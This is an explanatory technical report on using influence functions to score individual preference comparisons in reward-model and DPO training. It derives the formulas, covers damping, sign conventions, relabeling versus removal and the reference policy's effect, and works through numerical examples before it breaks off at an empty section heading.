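# Influence function estimates for reward model and direct preference optimization losses

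## What does it mean to estimate the influence of one preference comparison?

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted slightly more or less. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how much a few unusual data points can change an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, worked with what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions to modern machine learning and used them to trace a model's predictions back to particular training points.

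When the model is a chat assistant, many of those training points are human comparisons. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train on the verdicts. Some verdicts are careless. Others reflect a bias, such as a preference for long answers or flattery, and the model may learn it. A developer with a hundred thousand comparisons cannot reread them all. An influence estimate scores each comparison, so the developer can first reread those that seem to have made the model worse.

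### Preference pairs and the two losses

A preference pair, or comparison, consists of a prompt, the response a labeler chose and the response the labeler rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to collect such pairs. The developer takes a language model that has had supervised fine-tuning (further training on high-quality examples of the task), samples two answers to each prompt and asks people which they prefer.

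*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes an example pair whose prompt asks whether Luxembourg is a member of the EU. The chosen response is "Yes, Luxembourg is a founding member of the European Union." The rejected response gives the same answer, then goes on to discuss treaties, dates and the Schengen Area. The label is a single bit that records which response won, but not by how much or why.

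A reward model is a network that gives a response a single score. Typically it is the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a number. To train it on pairs, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the popular rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^+$ for the chosen response, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $r_\theta$ for the score under parameters $\theta$. The model sets the probability that $y^+$ wins to

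$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y^+)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y^+)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y^-)}} = \sigma(m), \qquad m = r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function and $m$ is the margin. The Bradley-Terry loss on the pair is minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$\ell_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma(m).$$

When the two scores are equal, the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so raising both by ten points doesn't change it.

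In the older recipe, the developer next tunes the language model by reinforcement learning so that it produces responses with high reward scores. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the goal of the reinforcement learning stage, which is high reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy. A policy here is just a language model, seen as a rule for producing responses. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen one, usually the supervised fine-tuned model, and a constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. For any given reward, the best policy $\pi$ has a known form. Solving that form for the reward gives

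$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it expensive even to estimate. Fortunately it depends on the prompt alone. A margin subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and the Bradley-Terry loss turns into a loss on the language model itself:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

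The expression in the large brackets is the implicit margin. It grows when training raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference policy, more than that of the rejected response. The reference policy is fixed during training, but it affects every influence score because it is part of every margin.

### Leave-one-out retraining

The obvious way to find out how one preference pair affected a model is to retrain on the rest of the dataset and compare the two models on some quantity of interest, called the query. The query is often the loss on a small validation set of pairs that the developer trusts. Statisticians call this procedure leave-one-out, and the change in the query is the pair's leave-one-out effect.

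*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that measuring the effect of every pair by leave-one-out takes one training run for each pair and one more for the full dataset. Min and colleagues trained reward models on 15,000 pairs, starting from Llama-3-8B. Leave-one-out on that dataset would take 15,001 fine-tuning runs.

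Even that count is too low. The effect of one example is small and training is random, so one run with the example and one without it may differ mainly because of that randomness. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, accounted for this in a small experiment. They trained GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) on only 1,024 text sequences and picked 50 of the sequences for removal. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each lacked one, keeping the initial weights and data order the same within a seed. Measuring 50 removals took 2,550 training runs. Using the same procedure for 15,000 preference pairs would take about 750,000 training runs of an eight-billion-parameter model.

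### The classical formula

Koh and Liang avoid the retraining by shifting the pair's weight in the training loss by an infinitesimal amount rather than deleting the pair. Calculus gives the effect of a change that small.

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on pair $i$, which may be the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model or the DPO loss. Training on $n$ pairs finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss. Now give pair $k$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

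$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta) + \epsilon\, \ell_k(\theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new parameters satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

This equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, which means that one can differentiate it with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon$ to zero. The first term changes only because the parameters move. Its derivative is $H$, the Hessian, times the rate at which they move, where $H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla^2 \ell_i(\hat\theta)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The second term contributes the gradient of pair $k$, since the rest of its derivative still carries a factor $\epsilon$ and vanishes. That leaves

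$$H \,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} + \nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1} \nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta).$$

The last step is the chain rule. If $Q(\theta)$ is the query, its rate of change is its own gradient times the rate at which the parameters move:

$$\mathcal{I}(k) = \frac{dQ(\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\,\nabla Q(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta).$$

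This is the classical influence formula, the negative of the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. Deleting the pair corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the formula predicts a leave-one-out effect of about $-\mathcal{I}(k)/n$. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. Large networks seldom meet these conditions, and how much this harms the estimates is an empirical question.

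The training gradient $\nabla \ell_k$ lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss on the pair would rise if that parameter increased. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. A pair that the model already gets right by a wide margin has a loss close to zero and usually a small gradient. The gradient for a preference pair combines contributions from both responses.

The query gradient $\nabla Q$ is the same kind of list for the query. If it points in roughly the same direction as the training gradient, a step that improves the model on the pair also improves it on the query.

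The inverse Hessian sits between the two gradients and accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. In directions where the training loss curves steeply, giving one pair slightly more weight barely moves the parameters, because moving them would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the dataset. In a nearly flat direction, the same gradient moves the parameters much further. Koh and Liang tested the effect of leaving out the inverse Hessian in a small classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test 7, although many of them actually hurt.

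Suppose a model has a single parameter, the training gradient is 0.2, the query gradient is −0.3 and the curvature is 0.5. Training on the pair lowers the parameter, and the query loss rises as the parameter falls. The influence is $-(-0.3) \times \frac{1}{0.5} \times 0.2 = 0.12$, so more weight on this pair raises the query loss. With 15,000 pairs in the dataset, deleting this one should lower the query loss by 0.12/15,000, or 0.000008. The randomness of an ordinary training run could swamp an effect of that size.

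### Damping and LoRA

The formula uses the inverse of the Hessian, which does not exist if the loss is flat in some direction, because the curvature there is zero. This can happen in a reward model whose final layer adds a constant to every score. The constant cancels out of every margin, so changing it has no effect on the Bradley-Terry loss. Nearly flat directions are also a problem because the formula divides by the curvature, and when the curvature is tiny, noise can dominate the influence score. Where the curvature is negative, as it can be when training stops before a minimum, that direction's contribution has the wrong sign.

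The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. This replaces $H^{-1}$ with $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a direction with curvature 0.0001 has its gradient multiplied by about 99 instead of 10,000, while the multiplier for a direction with curvature 5 is almost unchanged. Koh and Liang used this value for an image classifier that had not finished converging, and they observe that damping is equivalent to a penalty on large parameter changes. A larger $\lambda$ gives steadier scores, but they then measure influence in a slightly different problem, where a stronger penalty holds the model near its current parameters.

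Size is the other practical obstacle. The Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter, and a language model has billions of parameters. Much of the published work on preference data therefore studies models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to each layer. Each addition is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. A rank-16 addition to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

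In an influence calculation on a LoRA model, $\theta$ stands for the added matrices alone, so the estimate describes how those matrices would change while the original weights stay fixed. Min and colleagues used LoRA with rank 16 for their reward models, which left about 42 million trainable parameters. One gradient of that length takes up a manageable 160 megabytes. The full Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries and take up some seven petabytes, so even with LoRA nobody computes it outright, and every score in practice uses an approximation of it.

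### Which sign means harm

Throughout this report, a positive score means that up-weighting the pair raises the query loss, so pairs with positive scores hurt the model on the query and pairs with negative scores help it. This convention follows from the formula, including its minus sign, and Min and colleagues also use it. Their terms can confuse readers, because they call pairs with positive scores "negatively-contributing".

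Other papers drop the minus sign. Zhang and colleagues take a high score to mean that the training gradient agrees with the validation gradient, and so that the pair is helpful. Li and colleagues take a positive score to predict that the query loss will rise if the pair is removed, so positive scores again mark helpful pairs. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also treats positive scores as helpful, and explains in a footnote why its formula has the opposite sign from Koh and Liang's. The two conventions contain the same information, but a developer who assumes that high scores mean harmful pairs, and deletes the top thousand from a tool where they mean helpful ones, will throw out the most useful data in the set.

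The magnitudes of influence scores are also hard to compare across papers. Sindlinger and colleagues drop the factor $1/n$ and rescale all gradients to the same length so that a few very large ones cannot dominate. The resulting scores can still rank training examples, but they no longer predict how much the loss would change.

### What a score is about

An influence score estimates the effect of slightly changing the weight of one pair while the rest of the dataset stays the same. Deleting one pair out of 15,000 is a small enough change for the approximation to make sense. Deleting a thousand at once may not be, and Koh and Liang left the effect of larger groups as an open question. The score also doesn't estimate what would happen if the developer swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Koh and Liang have a separate formula for replacing an example with an altered version, and it uses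 the difference between the gradients of the two versions.

The score also depends on the model and the query. Zhang and colleagues computed scores for two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, and concluded that a pair that benefits one model may harm another. Whether the labeler made a mistake does not depend on which model later trains on the pair, so the score cannot measure labeling mistakes as such.

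The choice of query matters in a similar way. Suppose the query is the loss on pairs in which the shorter response always won. If a labeler sensibly preferred a long answer because the short one left out half the instructions, that pair may well teach the model to score long answers higher. If so, the pair's influence on the query is positive even though its label is correct.

Min and colleagues saw this in real data. They scored the original labels of a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, using a query of the kind just described, and had people re-examine the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores. The reviewers judged 47 of the labels wrong and 38 right, and called the other 15 ties. In a random sample of 100 pairs, they found 13 wrong labels. The labels with the most harmful scores were therefore much more likely to be wrong, but flipping all 100 would have corrected 47 and made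 38 correct ones wrong.

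## What does the pairwise reward-model loss change in the formula?

The classical formula uses the gradient of the training loss on one pair and the curvature of the loss over the whole dataset. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the reward model only through the margin $m$, so the algebra for both is short.

### The gradient of one pair

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the parameters:

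$$\nabla \ell = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\nabla m, \qquad \nabla m = \nabla r_\theta(x,y^+) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y^-).$$

The number $1-\sigma(m)$ is the probability that the model gives to the labeler's rejected response, so it measures how wrong the model is about the pair. The vector $\nabla m$ is the direction in parameter space that widens the margin fastest. When this gradient goes into the classical formula, the two minus signs cancel:

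$$\mathcal{I}(k) = \big(1-\sigma(m_k)\big)\,\nabla Q^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla m_k.$$

If the query is the Bradley-Terry loss on a trusted pair $q$, its gradient has the same form, which brings one minus sign back:

$$\mathcal{I}(k) = -\big(1-\sigma(m_q)\big)\big(1-\sigma(m_k)\big)\,\nabla m_q^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla m_k.$$

The two factors in parentheses are probabilities of error. Both are positive, so they affect only the size of the score, and its sign depends on the product at the end. If giving pair $k$ more weight widens the trusted pair's margin, the score is negative and pair $k$ helps; if the margin narrows, the score is positive and pair $k$ hurts.

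DPO defines the margin differently, but Zhang and colleagues find that a pair still enters the formula as the difference between its two responses' gradients.

### The curvature

Differentiating the gradient once more takes the product rule, because both $\sigma(m)$ and $\nabla m$ change with the parameters:

$$\nabla^2 \ell = \sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^\top \;-\; \big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\nabla^2 m.$$

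The term with $\nabla m\,\nabla m^\top$ comes from the bend in the loss curve itself and is never negative in any direction. The term with $\nabla^2 m$ comes from the network's own second derivatives and can have either sign. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the part that cannot go negative, averaged over the dataset:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(m_i)\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\,\nabla m_i\,\nabla m_i^\top.$$

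If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, $\nabla m$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The second derivatives of the margin are then zero, so $G$ equals the Hessian exactly. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics* that this linear case is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. They use $G$ to choose the pairs most worth sending to labelers. Statisticians call $G$ the Fisher information, and it measures how precisely the data determine the parameters.

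The weight $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ peaks at 1/4, when the model assigns the two responses equal probabilities of winning. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives the same limit on the information one label provides about a difference in reward, and shows that the limit is lower for inattentive labelers. If a labeler's choices respond half as strongly to the difference, the limit falls to a quarter of its former value.

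For a network, dropping the $\nabla^2 m$ term is an approximation, but it should be a decent one. The term carries the factor $1-\sigma(m)$, so it almost disappears for pairs the model already gets right. It also tends to average out when the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the model gives a response an 80% chance of winning, and labelers do choose it 80% of the time. The dropped term is $-0.2\,\nabla^2 m$ when they choose that response and $+0.8\,\nabla^2 m$ when they choose the other, so its average is $(0.8 \times (-0.2) + 0.2 \times 0.8)\,\nabla^2 m = 0$. The cancellation is incomplete if the model is overconfident or if labelers share a bias the model has not learned.

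The matrix $G$ also does not depend on which response was preferred. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the signs of $m$ and $\nabla m$, which changes neither the weight nor the product $\nabla m\,\nabla m^\top$. At fixed parameters, the labels affect an influence score only through the gradients.

### What the two responses share drops out

Because $\nabla m$ is a difference, a pair trains the model only on how its two responses differ. Both responses in the Luxembourg pair contain the correct answer, so its contribution to $\nabla m$ cancels to the extent that the network processes it the same way in both. The contrast between brevity and padding remains. The pair can therefore have a large influence on how the model scores long answers and almost none on how it scores facts about Luxembourg.

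Shared offsets cancel completely, which is why Shen and colleagues leave the final layer's constant out of their linear model. A network may also learn an offset that varies with the prompt, for example by giving higher scores to every answer to an easy question. No comparison between two answers to the same prompt can detect such an offset. (Shen and colleagues also study comparisons across prompts, and those can.)

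$G$ has zero curvature along a direction that changes only these offsets, so the damped inverse multiplies any component in that direction by $1/\lambda$. This is harmless in exact arithmetic, because every training gradient is zero along that direction. Directions in which training pairs rarely differ cause more trouble. If only a handful of pairs contrast a polite refusal with a rude one, the rest of the dataset adds little curvature in that direction, and those few pairs can have very high scores on a query about refusals.

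The length of the loss gradient also depends on the length of $\nabla m$. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) grouped preference pairs by margin, so that the model was about equally wrong about every pair in a group. Within each group, the gradient was larger for pairs whose responses lay farther apart in the network's final layer. For the scoring layer's weights, the gradient's length is exactly $1-\sigma(m)$ times the distance between the two final-layer representations. For the rest of the network, they derive only an upper bound on the length, under a smoothness assumption.

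They contrast a safety pair, in which one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, with a coding pair, in which the solutions are identical except for a single logical error that breaks one of them. Labelers may be equally sure about both pairs, but the coding pair produces a much weaker gradient, even when the model ranks it wrongly. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, reasoning pairs had the smallest average gradients of any category.

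Influence scores have the same bias, so a list of the most harmful pairs will tend to favor those with very different responses over those with one decisive mistake. The inverse curvature offsets some of this bias, since directions in which pairs differ only slightly also have low curvature, but damping limits the correction. Xie and colleagues divide each pair's loss by the distance between its representations, which raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category by more than 5% in their best results. A developer who trains this way has to use the same weights in the gradients and the curvature matrix so that the scores match the loss used in training.

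### How the margin scales a score

The table gives the quantities that depend on the margin alone. The last column applies to relabeling, which comes up below.

| Margin $m$ | Gradient factor $1-\sigma(m)$ | Curvature weight $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ | Relabeling multiple $1/(1-\sigma(m))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 1.02 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 8.39 |
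| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 55.6 |

A pair that the model gets wrong by 4 points has about 55 times the gradient factor of one it gets right by 4 points. This helps find labeling mistakes, because a model that has learned the general pattern tends to rank carelessly labeled pairs opposite to their labels. However, the factor never exceeds 1, so it is only slightly larger for a pair with a margin of −10 than for one with a margin of −4.

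Koh and Liang note the same factor in logistic regression and conclude that outliers can dominate the parameters. But an example's influence depends on more than how wrong the model is about it. In a test on spam filtering, they flipped the labels of 10% of the training emails, then compared ways of choosing which emails a person should check first. Ranking emails by their influence on their own loss found the flipped labels with fewer checks than ranking them by training loss.

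At the other end of the table, pairs that the model fits well score near zero. For most of them the low score is right, but some may be mistakes that the model has memorized, and their low scores are partly due to damping. Suppose a pair's margin gradient $\nabla m$ has length 1 and is orthogonal to every other pair's. The curvature in that direction is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))/n$. Dividing the gradient by the curvature cancels the factor $1-\sigma(m)$, so the undamped formula predicts that removing the pair would cut its own margin by $1/\sigma(m)$, which is about 1 when the margin is 4. With 15,000 pairs and a damping of 0.01, the predicted cut is only about 0.0001, because the damping is much larger than the curvature.

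### Removing a pair or relabeling it

A developer who finds a bad label can delete the pair or swap its two responses. Both effects follow from the same gradient. Removing the pair takes away its contribution to the average loss, which moves the parameters by approximately

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{remove}} = \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)H^{-1}\nabla m.$$

Relabeling takes away that contribution and adds the gradient of the swapped pair. The swapped pair has margin $-m$, and its gradient works out to $+\sigma(m)\nabla m$. The change in the gradient is therefore $\sigma(m)\nabla m + (1-\sigma(m))\nabla m$, which is just $\nabla m$, and

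$$\Delta\theta_{\text{relabel}} = -\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla m.$$

Relabeling a pair moves the parameters in the same direction as removing it, but $1/(1-\sigma(m))$ times as far. *DIVINE* (2021) derives the corresponding result for logistic regression, also using the fact that the two sigmoid factors sum to one.

For a pair with a margin of 0, relabeling has twice the effect of removal. For a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a large margin, the two effects are almost the same, because the pair's gradient weight, $1-\sigma(m)$, is already close to its maximum of 1. The ratio is large only for pairs that the model fits well. Removing a pair with a margin of 4 has little effect, because the model would probably have ranked its responses that way anyway. Swapping its label adds a comparison that contradicts what the model has learned, and the effect is 56 times as large. Removal and relabeling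 can therefore rank pairs differently, and a developer who plans to correct labels should first divide each removal score by $1-\sigma(m)$.

Experiments with simpler classifiers agree with the direction of this result. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) looked for the smallest set of training labels to change in order to flip a logistic regression's prediction on one test example. They needed to relabel fewer examples than they would have had to remove, and relabeling less than 2% of the training set was often enough. Their method adds up the first-order effects of single examples until the predicted probability crosses the threshold, which often overestimated the effect of relabeling. On movie reviews represented by word counts, the method found a set for every test example, but only 72% of the predictions flipped after relabeling and retraining.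 On student essays, 52% of the sets it found flipped the prediction.

### Convex in the margin, not in the weights

The classical derivation assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction. Min and colleagues list this among the standard assumptions before putting the Bradley-Terry loss into the formula. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trace changes in a model's trustworthiness back to its training data. They write that their loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry and DPO losses, "are all convex", and conclude that influence approximations are theoretically sound for them.

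The pairwise loss is convex in the margin $m$, since its second derivative, $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, is always positive. However, an influence function uses derivatives with respect to the network's weights. The margin is not a linear function of those weights, so the loss may not be convex in them.

An example with two weights shows the difference. Let the reward be a feature multiplied by $a$ and then by $b$, and take one pair whose feature difference is 1, so that the margin is $m = ab$. At both $a = b = 2$ and $a = b = -2$, the margin is 4 and the loss is 0.018. Halfway between these points, at $a = b = 0$, the loss is 0.693. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so this loss is not convex in the weights. At the midpoint $\nabla m$ is zero, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is also zero, but the full Hessian has curvature +0.5 in one direction and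 −0.5 in another.

LoRA models have the same structure, because each update to a weight matrix is the product of two trained matrices. The reward would therefore not be linear in the LoRA parameters even if the underlying model were linear.

Convexity in the margin does guarantee that $G$ has no negative curvature, so any positive amount of damping makes $G + \lambda I$ invertible. The same is not true of the full Hessian. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, work with the second derivatives of a one-billion-parameter reward model and add damping of 0.01 "to guarantee positive definiteness", meaning upward curvature in every direction. That amount is enough only if the curvature is above −0.01 in every direction, and in the two-weight example it reaches −0.5. Convexity in the margin does not establish whether a real reward model has curvature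 below −0.01 after training, so one would have to measure it.

In some uses of the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is convex in the parameters. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two language models. The ranking gives each model one parameter, its score, and every margin is the difference between two scores. The site fixes one model's score, which removes the flat direction without damping.

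Huang and colleagues used influence functions to identify the votes that most supported the leader's advantage, then removed them and refitted the ranking. Dropping 0.003% of the votes, or two out of about 57,000, was enough to change the top model. When they dropped 1% of the votes at random, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. The refitting confirms that the votes identified by influence scores mattered. It is weak evidence of accuracy on a reward model with millions of trained weights, whose loss, unlike the ranking model's, is not guaranteed to be convex.

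### An example with two features

A reward with two features is small enough to work through by hand. Let the reward be 0.5 times a response's length plus 1.0 times its quality, both in arbitrary units, so that $\theta = (0.5, 1.0)$. The training set has three pairs, each described by the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's:

- Pair A is (2, 0): the chosen response is longer and equally good.
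- Pair B is (−1, 2): the chosen response is shorter and better.
- Pair C is (2, −1): the chosen response is longer and worse.

The query is the loss on a trusted pair with difference (−2, 1), in which the shorter and better response won. This is pair C with the label reversed.

Each pair's margin is the dot product of its difference and the parameters. The margins are $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ for pair A, $-0.5 + 2 = 1.5$ for pair B and $1 - 1 = 0$ for pair C. The gradient factors are therefore 0.269, 0.182 and 0.5, and the curvature weights are 0.197, 0.149 and 0.25.

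Next comes the averaged Gauss-Newton matrix. Each pair contributes its weight times the product of its difference with itself:

$$G = \frac{1}{3}\left[0.197\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 0.149\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\-2&4\end{pmatrix} + 0.25\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}\right] \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.645&-0.266\\-0.266&0.282\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding damping of 0.1 to the diagonal and inverting gives

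$$(G+0.1I)^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.786&1.243\\1.243&3.482\end{pmatrix}.$$

The query pair has a margin of $-1 + 1 = 0$, so its gradient is $-0.5 \times (-2, 1) = (1, -0.5)$. The inverse matrix turns this into approximately $(1.164, -0.498)$. To get each score, take the dot product of that vector with the pair's difference and multiply by the pair's gradient factor:

| Pair | Dot product | Gradient factor | Influence score |
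|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 0) | 2.33 | 0.269 | +0.63 |
| B (−1, 2) | −2.16 | 0.182 | −0.39 |
| C (2, −1) | 2.83 | 0.500 | +1.41 |

Pairs A and C train the model to reward length and raise the query loss, while pair B lowers it. Most of the difference between A's and C's effects comes from the gradient factor, because the model already scores A's preferred response higher but scores C's two responses about equally.

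Dividing each score by 3, the number of pairs, gives the predicted effect of removal. Removing C should lower the query loss by 0.47, and removing A should lower it by 0.21. For relabeling, the predicted drops are 0.94 for C and 0.78 for A. Neither drop is possible, because the query loss starts at 0.69 and cannot fall below zero. The first-order formula is inaccurate here because each pair makes up a third of the data. With 15,000 pairs, the same scores would predict changes 5,000 times smaller, and a first-order estimate would be far more reasonable.

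The example also violates the classical formula's assumption that the parameters minimize the training loss. At $(0.5, 1.0)$, the average gradient is about $(-0.45, 0.05)$, so further training would raise the weight on length. This loss has no minimum, because the parameters $(1, 1)$ rank all three pairs correctly, and scaling them up widens every margin and keeps lowering the loss.

Koh and Liang show what a score means at such a point, provided that a minimum is close. A single Newton step (a jump to where the local curvature puts the minimum) taken after up-weighting a pair has one part that is the same for every pair and another that depends on the pair. The formula tracks the second part.

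The example has a minimum if we treat the damping as a real penalty and add 0.05 times the squared length of $\theta$ to the training loss. The minimum is then at about (1.16, 1.07), and the scores of A, B and C become +0.54, −0.86 and +1.37. The pairs stay in the same order, but the helpful pair's score more than doubles.

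## How does the reference policy affect scores under DPO?

DPO's implicit margin compares the policy in training with the frozen reference policy. Write $d_\theta$ for the policy's log-probability difference between the two responses in a pair, and $d_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy's:

$$d_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x), \qquad d_{\text{ref}} = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x).$$

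The implicit margin is then $m = \beta(d_\theta - d_{\text{ref}})$.

### The DPO influence formula

The reference policy's weights do not change during training, so $d_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant for each pair and contributes nothing to the gradient. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, and let $u = g^+ - g^-$. The margin's gradient is $\nabla m = \beta u$, and the gradient of the loss is

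$$\nabla \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,(g^+ - g^-).$$

A training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $1-\sigma(m)$. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the method could make the language model degenerate.

Substituting the gradient into the classical formula gives the influence of training pair $k$ on the DPO loss of a trusted pair $q$:

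$$\mathcal{I}(k) = -\beta^2\,\big(1-\sigma(m_q)\big)\big(1-\sigma(m_k)\big)\; u_q^\top H^{-1} u_k.$$

Zhang and colleagues write the score for a validation set of $V$ pairs. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix and drop the minus sign, so their positive scores mark helpful pairs:

$$\text{IF}(k) = \beta\big(1-\sigma(m_k)\big)\left\langle \frac{\beta}{V}\sum_{q=1}^{V}\big(1-\sigma(m_q)\big)\,u_q,\;\; u_k \right\rangle.$$

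The angle brackets denote a dot product. The left vector is the direction in parameter space that most improves performance on the validation set, and the right vector is the direction in which training on the pair moves the parameters.

The Gauss-Newton matrix becomes

$$G = \frac{\beta^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(m_i)\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\,u_i u_i^\top.$$

Every $m$ depends on the reference policy, which therefore affects a score through the weight of the training pair, the weights of the query pairs and the curvature. No $u$ depends on it.

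### The same pair under different references

Suppose the policy's log-probability difference on a pair is 20, which makes the chosen response about 485 million times as probable as the rejected one. Gaps this large are not unusual between whole responses, because a response's probability is a product over many tokens. The table gives the pair's weight, $1-\sigma(m)$, for three reference policies and three values of $\beta$.

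| Reference difference $d_{\text{ref}}$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.574 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −10 | 0.426 | 0.047 | 0.0000003 |

In the middle column, the policy difference is 20. If the reference difference is also 20, the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. If the reference difference is −10, the policy has moved 30 units toward the chosen response, so the margin is 3 and the weight is about 0.047. The policy and its gradients are the same in both cases, but the pair's score is about a tenth as large in the second, provided the curvature and the query's weights stay the same.

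With a reference difference of 50, the policy still strongly prefers the chosen response, but less strongly than the reference policy does. The margin is −3, which gives the pair nearly the largest possible weight. A high weight under DPO therefore shows that the policy has moved away from the labeler's choice relative to the reference, though it may still rank the pair correctly.

The reference policy can change a score's sign. Suppose the query has two pairs, and a training pair widens one margin and narrows the other by the same amount. The sign of the training pair's score then depends on which query pair has the larger weight, and the reference policy affects both weights.

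Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, describe the reference model as a "data weight adjuster". They train a model once, then use it as the reference policy for a second DPO run that starts from the original supervised model. If the first run was also DPO with the same $\beta$, each pair's margin at the start of the second run is the negative of its margin at the end of the first. A pair that ended at +2 now starts with a weight of 0.881, and one that ended at −2 starts with 0.119. The first of these pairs therefore has about seven times the weight of the other at the first step, even though the pairs and the starting policy are the same as in the first run.

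The method raised scores by an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard, two instruction-following benchmarks. Down-weighting the pairs that the first run could not fit probably reduces the effect of some careless labels, but it also reduces the effect of correct comparisons that were hard for the model to fit.

### The first step of training

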